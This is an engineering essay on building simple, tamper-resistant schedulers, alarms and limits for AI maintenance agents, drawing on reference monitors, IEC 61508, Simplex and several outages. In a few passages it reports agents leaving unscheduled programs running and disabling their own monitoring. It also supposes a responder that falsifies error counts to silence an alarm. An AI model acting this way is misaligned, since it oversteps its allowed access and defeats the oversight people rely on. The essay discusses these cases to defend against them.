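Computer security researchers have dealt with this question since at least 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Some users could write their own programs, and one of them might be a spy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor. It checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do, then allows or refuses it.

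Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof. The system must always invoke it, since any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". One of the US government's standard security controls still requires the same properties, according to UpGuard's guide to it, *AC-25*.

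Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program within its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the check wasn't always invoked. If the operating system itself were treated as the monitor, someone would have to analyse it and its supporting software, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson considered that far too many. Security testers had also broken into the system in several exercises.

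Those break-ins help explain why Anderson wanted something small. The Air Force already used "tiger teams" that tried to break into its computers, and no team he knew of had failed yet. But he pointed out that if a team finds no flaws, nobody knows whether the system is secure or the team wasn't good enough. The only alternative he saw was complete analysis, which is possible only for something small. The Linux kernel, which would run beneath many dispatchers today, has tens of millions of lines of code. A designer who wants to claim Anderson's kind of assurance has to run the dispatcher on much simpler equipment or admit that the claim covers only the top layer.

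The dispatcher also doesn't meet the second requirement, because it handles only the start of each run, while a reference monitor handles every action during the run. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash left two programs running that no scheduler had started, and a dispatcher wouldn't have detected them. To get the protection Anderson described, the payment service needs a permission check before every restart, as well as a dispatcher to start every responder.

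### Formal credit in factories and reactors

Safety engineers recommend simplicity, and their standards let a simple part qualify with less backup than a complex one. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A function that rarely has to act may fail at most one time in 10 at SIL 1 and one time in 100 at SIL 2.

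IEC (1999) sorts the parts of such a system into Type A and Type B. A part is Type A if engineers know how all its components can fail, can completely determine what it does when they fail, and have dependable failure data from actual use. Otherwise, it is Type B. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text, that switches and valves are generally Type A, while controllers are usually Type B because of their software.

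The table gives the highest level a designer may claim for a part if fewer than 60% of its failures are either harmless or detected by its own diagnostics.

| | Tolerates no faults | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Type B | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

A designer can therefore use a single switch for a SIL 1 function but would need two controllers if equally few of their failures were harmless or detected. The gap narrows as that share rises, and above 99% the two types get the same levels. The 2010 edition also has a route that ignores the types if the manufacturer can document extensive experience with the part. So the standard seems to value simplicity mainly as a substitute for evidence.

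AI responders will struggle to supply that other evidence. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that "proven in use" should mean 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A responder that runs for half an hour at a time would need 60 million runs to reach that total. Lundteigen also warns that a software upgrade can invalidate the data, and companies replace their AI models far more often than they replace valves.

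The standard's rule for combining parts matters even more for a split system. If a function depends on a single chain of parts, the part with the lowest level sets the level of the whole chain. Repairing the payment service depends on a sensor, a trigger, a dispatcher and a responder, so improving the trigger can't raise the repair function above the responder's level. Stopping the responder after 30 minutes depends only on a clock and a switch, so that function gets the full benefit of their simplicity. Applying the tables to an AI model is only an analogy, because they concern hardware faults and IEC 61508 has separate requirements for software, but the weakest part still limits the whole chain.

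Nuclear regulators waive a precaution for systems simple enough to test exhaustively. A reactor's safety system has redundant channels so that one can fail without harm, but if they use identical software, one design mistake can disable them all. The usual remedy is to add a second system with a different design. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also accepts exhaustive testing. The applicant must test every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program and every change of state, and check all the outputs each time. For a continuous measurement such as temperature, the tests must cover the full operating range and include readings beyond it.

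If the applicant does all this on a system that accurately represents the one it will install, and accounts for the system acting when it shouldn't, the reviewer can stop considering that kind of shared failure. A 32-case dispatcher on dedicated hardware might qualify. Few other systems would, since the NRC says digital systems generally can't be fully tested unless their design is relatively simple.

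### Simplex: a simple part that limits a complex one

A 30-minute time limit controls the responder only crudely, because a lot can happen before it expires. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a way for a simple part to limit a complex one throughout its work. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) argued that a simple, reliable core that can handle the critical functions when the complex software fails matters more for robustness than the common approach of building the same software in several different ways. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described the resulting design, called Simplex, as keeping the safety of the simple program while gaining the features of the complex one.

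Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that she can prove correct and a fast one that she can't. She runs them separately. The fast program may rearrange the list but can't add, remove or change items. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once, and the system uses the list if it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct however bad the fast program is. Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

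Controlling an aircraft is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is the right one. Simplex asks a different question, which is whether the simple controller could still recover if the system carried out the command. Let $x$ be the present state and $u$ the command that the complex controller proposes. Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that would result, and $R$ the set of states from which the simple controller, with its command $s(x)$, can keep the aircraft stable. Then

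$$\text{command} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } f(x,u) \in R, \\ s(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the aircraft starts in $R$ and the simple controller never takes it out of $R$, then it stays in $R$ whatever the complex controller proposes. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, but it does require $f$ to be accurate, or at least pessimistic.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers understood those laws well because they had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

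Simplex works only under conditions that Sha spells out. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switching mechanism. The simple part must run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers chose to allow for.

A scheduler gives much less protection than a Simplex-style check. It controls when the complex part starts, and perhaps when it ends, but it needn't check anything in between. Suppose the payment service has ten servers and the responder tries to restart all of them at once. A scheduler with a 30-minute limit would allow this in the first minute, while a Simplex-style check that required at least eight running servers would refuse the command. Stopping a run at the time limit may also interrupt a repair and leave, say, three servers switched off, so the system also needs a simple program that can restore the last working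 arrangement.

However, the payment service has no simple controller that can repair every breakdown, or it wouldn't need the responder. The simple part can therefore guarantee only that a repair doesn't make things much worse. That guarantee is still useful, especially for actions that can be reversed, such as adding a server. The check should always block deletion of the only copy of a customer database, because that can't be undone.

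It's hard to see what $R$ would be for the goal of keeping code secure. Undoing a change to a company's code doesn't undo a theft of data that happened while the change was in place, and no short test shows that a change is free of security holes. In Holloran's setup, a person reviews every proposed change before it takes effect. That may be the best check available, but it isn't a simple component.

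### When every part works and the system doesn't

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. If she's right, checking each component separately isn't enough to ensure safety.

Suppose the payment service's dispatcher lacks the cooling-down state. A responder restarts the ten servers one at a time, taking two minutes for each, and a tenth of all requests fail during the restarts. These failures set off the one-hour rule, which is still firing when the run ends, so the dispatcher starts another responder. The new responder finds recent failures on every server and restarts them all again. The rule has correctly reported errors, the dispatcher has correctly responded to an alarm, and restarting a failing server is part of the responder's job.

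Simple parts do help here, because a designer can work out in advance how the loop will behave. With Google's shorter second window, the alarm stops within the ten-minute cooling-down period, which breaks the loop. The short list of permitted actions also helps, because the designer can ask what repeated restarts would do to the error rate without knowing why the responder would order them. But the calculation has to include the responder's decisions, which are the only part of the loop that nobody can list.

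The cooling-down period raises another objection, that a correct rule can encode the wrong requirement. If a total outage begins just as a run ends, the dispatcher ignores the alarm for ten minutes, and the service loses almost a quarter of its monthly allowance. All 32 tests still pass, because the designer specified that the dispatcher should ignore the alarm. Lundteigen makes the same point about hardware, that a perfectly reliable device won't be safe if it isn't fit for its purpose. For example, the level of liquid in a tank can be measured in several ways, but perhaps only one or two will give the true level in a particular tank.

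An engineer who reads the page can at least find that line and object to it, for instance by asking for an exception when every request fails. But reading helps only with what the page covers. If the service charges customers twice, no request fails and none of the 32 cases applies. Someone has to notice that the page doesn't mention wrong charges, and keeping the page short doesn't make that more likely.

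A standing component can also stop being simple because it has too many parts. Elks (2024), in *Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen*, follows the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in separating how hard a system is to understand from the complexity of the system itself, which includes the number and variety of its components, interfaces and links. A company with thousands of alert rules may have a standing component that nobody understands, even if each rule fits on one line.

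The number of cases to test depends on whether the rules interact. If ten 32-case dispatchers are independent, a tester has $10 \times 32 = 320$ cases to check. If each can affect all the others, there are $32^{10}$, or about $10^{15}$, which would take about 36 years to check at a million tests a second. Keeping the rules independent therefore helps more than shortening any one of them. But independence is difficult to achieve in maintenance, where many rules watch the same servers and start responders that draw on the same budget. The NRC warns that digital systems with shared resources or connections between them can have unidentified dependencies and unintended interactions. Adding a separate backup has its own drawbacks. NEI (2023), from the US nuclear industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, argues that backup systems of a different design make a plant more complex and divert resources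 from work that matters more for safety.

A critic could accept all of this and still say that it misses the main danger. The trigger is simple only because the responder now makes the difficult judgements, such as what caused the errors and whether a repair is worth the risk. The nightly security audit is the extreme case. Its trigger is just a clock and the responder does everything else, so proving things about the clock does little to show that the audit is safe.

 

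Most of this objection holds, and it also follows from IEC 61508's rule about chains. The split still provides a place to put limits. A responder with half an hour and two permitted actions can misjudge the cause of the errors, but it can't do everything a mistaken administrator could. Those limits have to come from something the responder can't change.

### Can the responder change what watches it?

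Anderson worried about a user who would modify the operating system to get around its security controls. AI upkeep makes his tamper-proof condition harder to meet, because changing the system is the responder's job. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A simpler monitor doesn't prevent this, because an agent with the right permissions can switch off a 32-case monitor as easily as it can switch off a language model.

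The responder can stop the alert rule by accident, even if it has good intentions and reads its instructions correctly. If the rule runs on one of the ten payment servers, an ordinary restart of that server interrupts it. If the responder replaces the server, the rule may never come back. The designer can prevent this by running the standing component on a separate machine, under an account that the responder can't use. Denying the responder the right to edit the trigger isn't enough, because it could still stop the trigger by turning off the machine.

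Engineers in other fields go further. The NRC mentions one-way hardware that lets a safety system send out readings without being exposed to outside commands. The payment service could use the same device in reverse, so that only error counts reach the alert rule. Sha and his collaborators planned to put the simple controller directly on a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. Both measures are much easier to apply to a component that does very little, which may be the best practical argument for simplicity.

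A sealed alert rule can still receive false measurements. Suppose the payment servers count their own failed requests, and a responder changes their software so that it records a failed payment as "pending". The recorded error rate drops to zero and the alarm stops, although nobody has touched the rule. The sensor therefore has to be protected too. A separate machine could make a small test payment every minute and check that the money arrives, which would give the rule a measurement that doesn't depend on the servers' records.

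The standing component still needs maintenance after it is sealed off. Passwords expire, the payment service moves to new addresses, and the test payments need a bank account with money in it. If the company gives this work to a responder, that responder needs permission to change the alarm and could therefore tamper with it. If people do the work, the company can't hand all of its upkeep over to AI, though a simple alarm keeps the remaining work small.

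## What happens when the scheduler or alarm itself fails?

An alarm that needs little maintenance is easy to forget, and its failure is hard to notice. If the payment service's alert rule stops working while the service is healthy, the company sees no change, because payments still go through and no responder starts. A responder that never starts doesn't leave the error message and unfinished log that it would if it crashed halfway through a repair. That is why people in *Agents of Chaos* had to notice for themselves when scheduled tasks failed to start.

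A scheduler or alarm can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. Engineers call this a latent failure. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration revised its standards for new airliners to reduce the risk of catastrophe from latent failures in critical systems such as flight controls.

Failures are harder to notice in triggers that rarely fire. If a nightly security audit normally emails someone a report, a missing report is a clue that something failed. An alert rule that fires twice a year could be broken for months before anyone had reason to check it.

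### The Ohio alarm in August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and to a program much like the payment service's alert rule. The program compared grid readings with fixed limits and alerted the control room when a reading crossed one. Shortly after 14:14 it stalled while processing an alarm, and new readings accumulated unprocessed.

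| Time | Alarm system | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | Voltages already falling |
| 14:27 | No alarm | A major line disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:41 | Main server fails and a backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | No alarm | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen | |
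| 15:32 | No alarm | A third major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | No alarm | The line that failed at 14:27 disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working | Smaller lines overload and fail |
| 16:05:57 | | A fourth major line disconnects and the cascade begins |

By 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. The Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. That is about 2.4% of the demand the blackout eventually cut off, but operators don't cut power to part of a city unless they know something is wrong.

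FirstEnergy had several of the usual protections. It had a backup server, but the alarm program moved to the backup in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each server failure automatically paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the control room. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. The staff and operators discussed restarting the whole system that afternoon, but they decided against it because it would have left the control room with even less information in the middle of an emergency. A full restart cured the fault the next morning.

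Neighbouring companies and FirstEnergy's own field staff also phoned to report signs of trouble. The operators discounted some of these calls because their screens showed nothing wrong. While both servers were down, the control room's paper charts kept scrolling, with the pens drawing the last valid reading as a flat line. A trigger for the payment service could fail in the same way if the error counter stopped and the rule kept comparing the counter's last healthy reading with the limit. Each reading therefore needs a time stamp, and the rule should treat an old reading as a fault.

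NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to decisions that people and organisations made, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space under its lines. Its alarm system could have warned operators of its own failure, but nobody had set it up to do so, even though the alarm program had failed before in other ways.

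Engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, needed about eight weeks to find the bug in about a million lines of code. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes it as a race condition, an error that appears only when two programs act in an unlucky order. Here, two programs wrote to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds, and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. GE said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

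Three million hours without such a failure is only enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software, for a total of nearly 900,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with almost one such failure a year among them. An unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid triggered the bug, so the failure rate was probably higher than average on days when operators needed the program.

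### AWS's empty address record

FirstEnergy's alarm was complex, with a million lines of code. In October 2025, AWS had a race condition among programs with much narrower jobs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how those programs broke the DynamoDB database, which many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through an address record, which lists the machines to contact. Those machines change constantly, so AWS automated updates to the record. One program, the Planner, checks the machines and periodically writes a new plan for the addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations. Each applies the latest plan independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in place.

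Late on 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor passed its check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
2. Another Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every address.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor started its routine cleanup of old plans and deleted the one that the delayed Enactor had just put back.

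At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the record for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia became empty. Deleting a plan that was in use also prevented any Enactor from applying later plans, so none of the three copies could repair the record and people had to do it by hand.

Each step makes sense by itself, and testing one Enactor alone would not have found the fault. The Enactor relied on an outdated check, much like a scheduler that checks permission only when someone creates a trigger. If the Enactor had compared the plans again each time it wrote an address, with no gap between comparing and writing, it would not have applied the old plan.

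The bug, which AWS calls a latent defect, caused an obvious failure. Customers' programs stopped connecting at once, and engineers started work immediately. They identified the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

Other parts of the standing machinery had also stopped by then. The program that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired. When the database came back, there were so many to renew that renewals timed out before the program could finish them, and it made no progress. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, and the leases were not all back until 5:28 AM. A separate program, which checks message queues and starts customers' software when a message arrives, had also failed and didn't restart by itself. Engineers restored it at 4:40 AM, more than two hours after most of the service it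 belongs to had recovered. That program is a trigger in the same sense as in the payment example, and the work it should have started waited while it was down.

### How long a dead alarm stays dead

IEC 61508, the standard that gives simple parts formal credit, also provides a way to calculate how much a silent failure matters. Let $\lambda$ be the number of silent failures a year and $T$ the time between tests, in years. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts $T/2$ before a test finds it. The share of time for which the alarm is dead is therefore

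$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

PFD, or "probability of failure on demand", is the chance that the alarm doesn't work when the service needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, call this name slightly misleading because the figure doesn't depend on how often the service needs the alarm. It can also be read as the average share of time the alarm is down.

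Suppose the payment service's alarm fails silently once every two years and somebody tests it every month. Then $\lambda = 0.5$ and $T = 1/12$, so the alarm is out of action about 2% of the time. If the service has four serious breakdowns a year, then about once in 12 years it will break down and no responder will start.

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a working component sends to show that it is still working. If something checks for the alarm's heartbeat every five minutes, the figure falls to about two in a million. That ignores the time it takes to repair the alarm after someone finds out. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) include a mean repair time $R$, which for a single alarm with undetected failures gives

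$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \lambda\left(\frac{T}{2} + R\right).$$

The table assumes a one-hour repair.

| How often the alarm is tested | Dead time per year before anyone knows | Dead time per year including repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 7.6 days | 7.6 days |
| Every day | 6 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Every 5 minutes | 75 seconds | 31 minutes |
| Every minute | 15 seconds | 30 minutes |

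Replacing monthly tests with a five-minute heartbeat saves a week of dead time a year, while shortening the interval to one minute saves only another minute. With a five-minute heartbeat in place, a designer gains much more from a spare alarm that is ready to run, or from an engineer who answers the phone at night. The AWS outage fits this pattern, because the engineers knew about it immediately and still needed over two and a half hours.

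The heartbeat figure also assumes that the test covers every way the alarm can fail. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes an emergency valve that operators can test fully only during a plant shutdown every four years. With that test alone, the valve's probability of failing on demand is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects a sticking valve but not one that leaks when closed, cuts this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would cut it only to 1.4%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't detect.

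The same happens with a heartbeat that confirms only that the alarm program is running. Suppose that one silent failure in five, or one every ten years, leaves the program running but unable to start a responder, perhaps because its password for the dispatcher has expired. With monthly full tests, these failures leave the alarm dead 0.4% of the time, more than a thousand times the heartbeat figure of two in a million. If the company drops the monthly tests because the heartbeat looks reassuring, there is a 39% chance that such a fault is present after five years. FirstEnergy's diagnostics missed its frozen alarm program in this way, because they counted it as running.

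A full test has to create a real alarm. For example, once a month a program could send failed test payments until the rule fires, then check that the dispatcher starts a responder with a harmless task. HSE's general advice is to test often enough to find a fault before a real emergency occurs, so the expected number of emergencies between tests should be far below one. With four breakdowns a year, that number is one third for monthly tests, which is too high, and about one thirteenth for weekly tests.

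All these figures assume that the alarm and the service fail independently, which probably wasn't true in Ohio. If one service breakdown in 100 also disables the alarm, say because both use the same network, then at four breakdowns a year both will fail together about once in 25 years. With the heartbeat and a one-hour repair, the two would be down at the same time by chance only about once in 4,000 years, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from shared causes of failure.

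### Skipping a run or starting it twice

A scheduler can also fail partway through starting a run. Suppose the dispatcher sends the command that starts a responder, then crashes before recording the start. When it restarts, it finds a run that was due and no record of a start. If it sends the command again, two responders may be running, and if it doesn't, there may be none. Recording the start first doesn't help, because the dispatcher could crash between the two steps.

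Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes Google's version of cron, the standard Unix program for starting jobs at set times. Google would generally rather skip a run than risk starting it twice, because a job's owner can usually run a skipped job later, but nobody can recall a newsletter that has gone out twice. That works for a cleanup task that runs every five minutes but not for a monthly payroll run, so Davidovič wants owners to monitor their own jobs and decide what to do about missed runs.

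The choice comes down to two costs. If $p$ is the probability that the first command got through, the dispatcher should send it again when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{skip}} > p\,C_{\text{double}}.$$

For a nightly backup, the dispatcher should try again even if the first attempt probably worked, because a second copy uses only a little storage and a missing one could mean losing a day of records. Retrying is riskier for the payment service's responder, because two responders restarting servers at the same time without coordinating could take down most of the ten servers. Skipping the retry delays the response by only a minute if the alert rule runs every minute and is still firing.

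Whether a lost signal does little harm depends on how the designer writes the trigger. If the rule fires for as long as the error rate is above the limit, the dispatcher gets a new signal every minute and can act on a later one. A rule that fires only when the rate crosses the limit sends one signal, and if the dispatcher loses it, the service can stay down indefinitely even though the alarm is working.

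Some jobs are idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same result as running them once. Designers can often make a task idempotent by naming the desired state instead of a change. "Add two servers" gives four new servers if it runs twice, while "make sure 12 servers are running" still gives 12. This approach is less reliable when the responder is an AI model, because the second run may find a half-finished repair, treat it as part of the problem and choose a different remedy. Preventing duplicate runs is therefore more important with an AI responder than with a fixed script.

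Google's scheduler also reduces the uncertainty by naming each run in advance and including its scheduled time in the name. After a crash, it can look up each name in the system that runs the jobs and start only the missing runs.

In Google's design, three copies of the scheduler keep a shared record, and only the leader may start jobs. If the leader fails, the others detect this within seconds and elect a new one, usually within a minute. A leader that loses its position has to stop giving commands immediately, even if it is in the middle of something. AWS's Enactors had no leader, and the slow one kept applying its old plan after the others had moved to newer ones. But without a leader, AWS's design can lose any two of its three copies and keep working with no election, while Google's needs a majority, or two of three.

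After an outage, a scheduler may have many missed runs to handle. If the payment service's one-minute checks stop for two hours, the dispatcher comes back to 120 missed checks, and only the newest is useful. Running them all would be pointless, and in AWS's lease system accumulated work prevented recovery. But if the missed jobs were 120 refunds, every one would still have to be paid. The dispatcher can't distinguish these cases unless the designer has recorded, for each job, what to do with missed runs.

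### Who watches the watcher?

If a heartbeat guards the alarm, something has to check the heartbeat, and that check can also fail silently. A person could do it in principle, but people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. In a passage quoted by Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, she cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to do the checking, which again raises the question of who notices when that alarm isn't working.

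Regulators have made one extra level of monitoring compulsory for part of the North American grid. NERC's standard *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, which federal regulators approved in 2016, applies to the organisations that oversee the grid across wide areas. It requires each of them to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails, but doesn't require a second monitor to check the first.

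Stopping there is reasonable because the risk shrinks quickly with each level, provided the levels fail independently. The payment service's alarm fails silently once every two years. If a watcher detects these failures but is down 2% of the time, the alarm fails unnoticed about once a century. Adding a second watcher that monitors the first, and is also down 2% of the time, reduces this to about once in 4,600 years. A designer could always add another watcher, but after two levels other risks are much larger.

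Alarms often don't fail independently. Suppose either of two alarms can start the responder, and each is dead 2% of the time because somebody tests them only once a month. If they fail independently, both are dead about 0.06% of the time. If one failure in ten disables both at once, both are dead 0.26% of the time, and four fifths of that comes from the shared failures. A third alarm of the same kind would barely reduce the time lost to shared failures.

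Watchers can also check each other, which avoids the need for an endless chain of them. Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes monitoring servers in different parts of the world that watch one another, so that when one region fails, another raises the alarm. The servers can still all fail together, despite being far apart. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, says the cause is often a new configuration, because the company gives every server the same one.

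Grafana uses a dead-man's switch, which acts when a signal stops, to catch a total failure of the alarm system that would otherwise look like health. One alert rule has a condition that is always true, so its alert should always be on. Every 15 minutes the alert travels through the same chain as a real one to an outside service, which raises the alarm if it receives nothing for an hour. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, part of a widely used set of monitoring tools, works on the same principle.

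The switch tests only the path its signal takes. The condition in Grafana's rule is always true, so the alert would keep arriving even if the error counter stopped supplying data. Allawala's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes a version at Airbnb that covers more of the path, because its rule fires only while the monitoring program is collecting measurements correctly. Neither version would detect a wrong limit in the rule that detects real problems.

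A fallback that activates when a component stops responding can also miss a component that returns wrong answers. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. The site was supposed to bypass an account-checking system if that system's responses failed. But the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

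How soon the switch should act is another trade-off between delay and false alarms. If the payment service's alarm sends a heartbeat every five minutes and the network loses one in 1,000, a switch that reacts to a single missing heartbeat will give a false alarm about every three and a half days. Waiting for two missing heartbeats in a row reduces that to about once in ten years and adds five minutes of delay. Network faults tend to come in bursts, so false alarms will be more frequent than that, but the extra delay is still short compared with an hour of repair.

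Whatever receives the heartbeat has to run separately from the system that sends it. Airbnb found that its monitoring depended on the same systems it was supposed to watch, so a failure could have disabled the tools for diagnosing it. The company moved its monitoring onto separate machines and a separate network path. A second group of servers monitors the first, and Allawala explains that building a third would have led to "an infinite regress". Instead, the second group sends a constant signal to an AWS service outside the monitoring system, and that service pages an engineer if the signal stops. An outside service can still share a supplier with the system it monitors, though. If the payment service and its watcher both rented machines in northern Virginia, a repeat of the AWS outage could stop both.

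The chain at Airbnb ends with an engineer on call. This avoids Bainbridge's problem, because the engineer only has to respond to a pager, not watch for trouble. People also hear about trouble in ways nobody designed, such as a customer's complaint or a call from a colleague at another company. Several such colleagues called FirstEnergy on the afternoon of the blackout, but the operators set some of those calls aside because their alarms were quiet. An engineer on call needs to know that a quiet alarm is weak evidence that all is well, and to have an independent way of checking, such as making a payment.

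### Why upkeep has no safe default

Trains have a much simpler solution. A vigilance device requires the driver to confirm at intervals that they are alert. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device applies the emergency brakes, as Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net* (2025) explains. Nobody has to receive a message or decide what to do. Designers can also make the brakes come on if the device loses power. Another watcher isn't needed to detect that kind of failure, because the failure itself stops the train.

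This works because a stopped train is usually safe, but the alarm for a payment service, an electricity grid or a hospital ward exists to prevent a stoppage. If that alarm fails, no automatic action can replace the missing vigilance, because the service still needs repairs and nobody knows which ones. The company could configure the dispatcher to start a responder whenever the heartbeat stops, but that responder depends on the same dispatcher, and somebody still has to notice if it never starts.

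The limits on the responder can be set to fail safely. If the clock that times the run fails, the responder's permission to restart servers can lapse, so it has to stop. A repair may be left unfinished, but the AI system doesn't keep running with no time limit. The part that stops responders therefore needs far less supervision to fail safely than the part that starts them.

A default that works for one machine can cause harm when it applies to many at once. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, remove any server that fails a health check, which is sensible when one server is faulty. On the morning of 20 October, delays elsewhere in the network made healthy servers fail their checks, and the automation removed so much capacity that some customers' connections failed. At 9:36 AM the engineers turned off automatic removal, and the healthy servers returned to use.

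The payment company must keep taking payments when its alarm fails, but the dispatcher could block software updates and optional maintenance until somebody repairs the alarm. These changes are common causes of breakdowns, so blocking them makes a new breakdown less likely while the service runs without an alarm. Disks can still fill up and cables can still break, so this is only a temporary measure while an engineer is on the way.

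## Can a series of bounded responses do unbounded harm?

An alarm that works can also do damage by starting too many responders. Suppose the payment service depends on a bank whose computers go down for 12 hours. Payments fail, the alert rule fires, and the dispatcher starts a responder. The responder can't repair the bank's computers, but each run is allowed to add up to 10% to the service's current capacity, so it adds the full 10% in case an overload is to blame. It stops after 30 minutes. The rule is still firing, so the dispatcher starts another responder, which does the same. After 24 runs the service has $1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$ times its original capacity, although every run obeyed its limit and no run scheduled another.

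The total depends heavily on how the designer words the limit.

| Limit | Capacity after 24 runs | Capacity after 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each run may add 10% of current capacity | 9.8 times | 97 times |
| Each run may add 10% of original capacity | 3.4 times | 5.8 times |
| Capacity may never exceed the original by more than 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The first two rows are per-run limits. If each run may add a share $c$, then $N$ runs can multiply capacity by $(1+c)^N$ in the first row and $1+Nc$ in the second, and both keep growing as long as new runs start. The third row is a cumulative limit on all the runs together.

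Harm can also build up without an emergency. If a nightly cleanup task is allowed to delete up to 1% of the stored records, and deletes the full 1% every night, only 2.6% of the original records are left after a year.

### Twenty-six small movements on Lion Air 610

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a bounded response that caused a disaster by repeating. Its engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow when the aircraft approached a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. To fix the control feel, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

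The trigger was about as simple as the payment service's alert rule. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS compared the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, with a threshold that depended on speed. The aircraft has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, one MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5°, out of a possible 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Boeing had set the limit at 0.6° but raised it after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speeds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control column. Using those switches also reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the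 stabiliser again.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a miscalibrated left sensor, which read about 21° higher than the right one. MCAS relied on the left sensor. It first pushed the nose down when the crew retracted the flaps, and extending them again temporarily disabled it. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the flight recorder recorded at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots in six and a half minutes.

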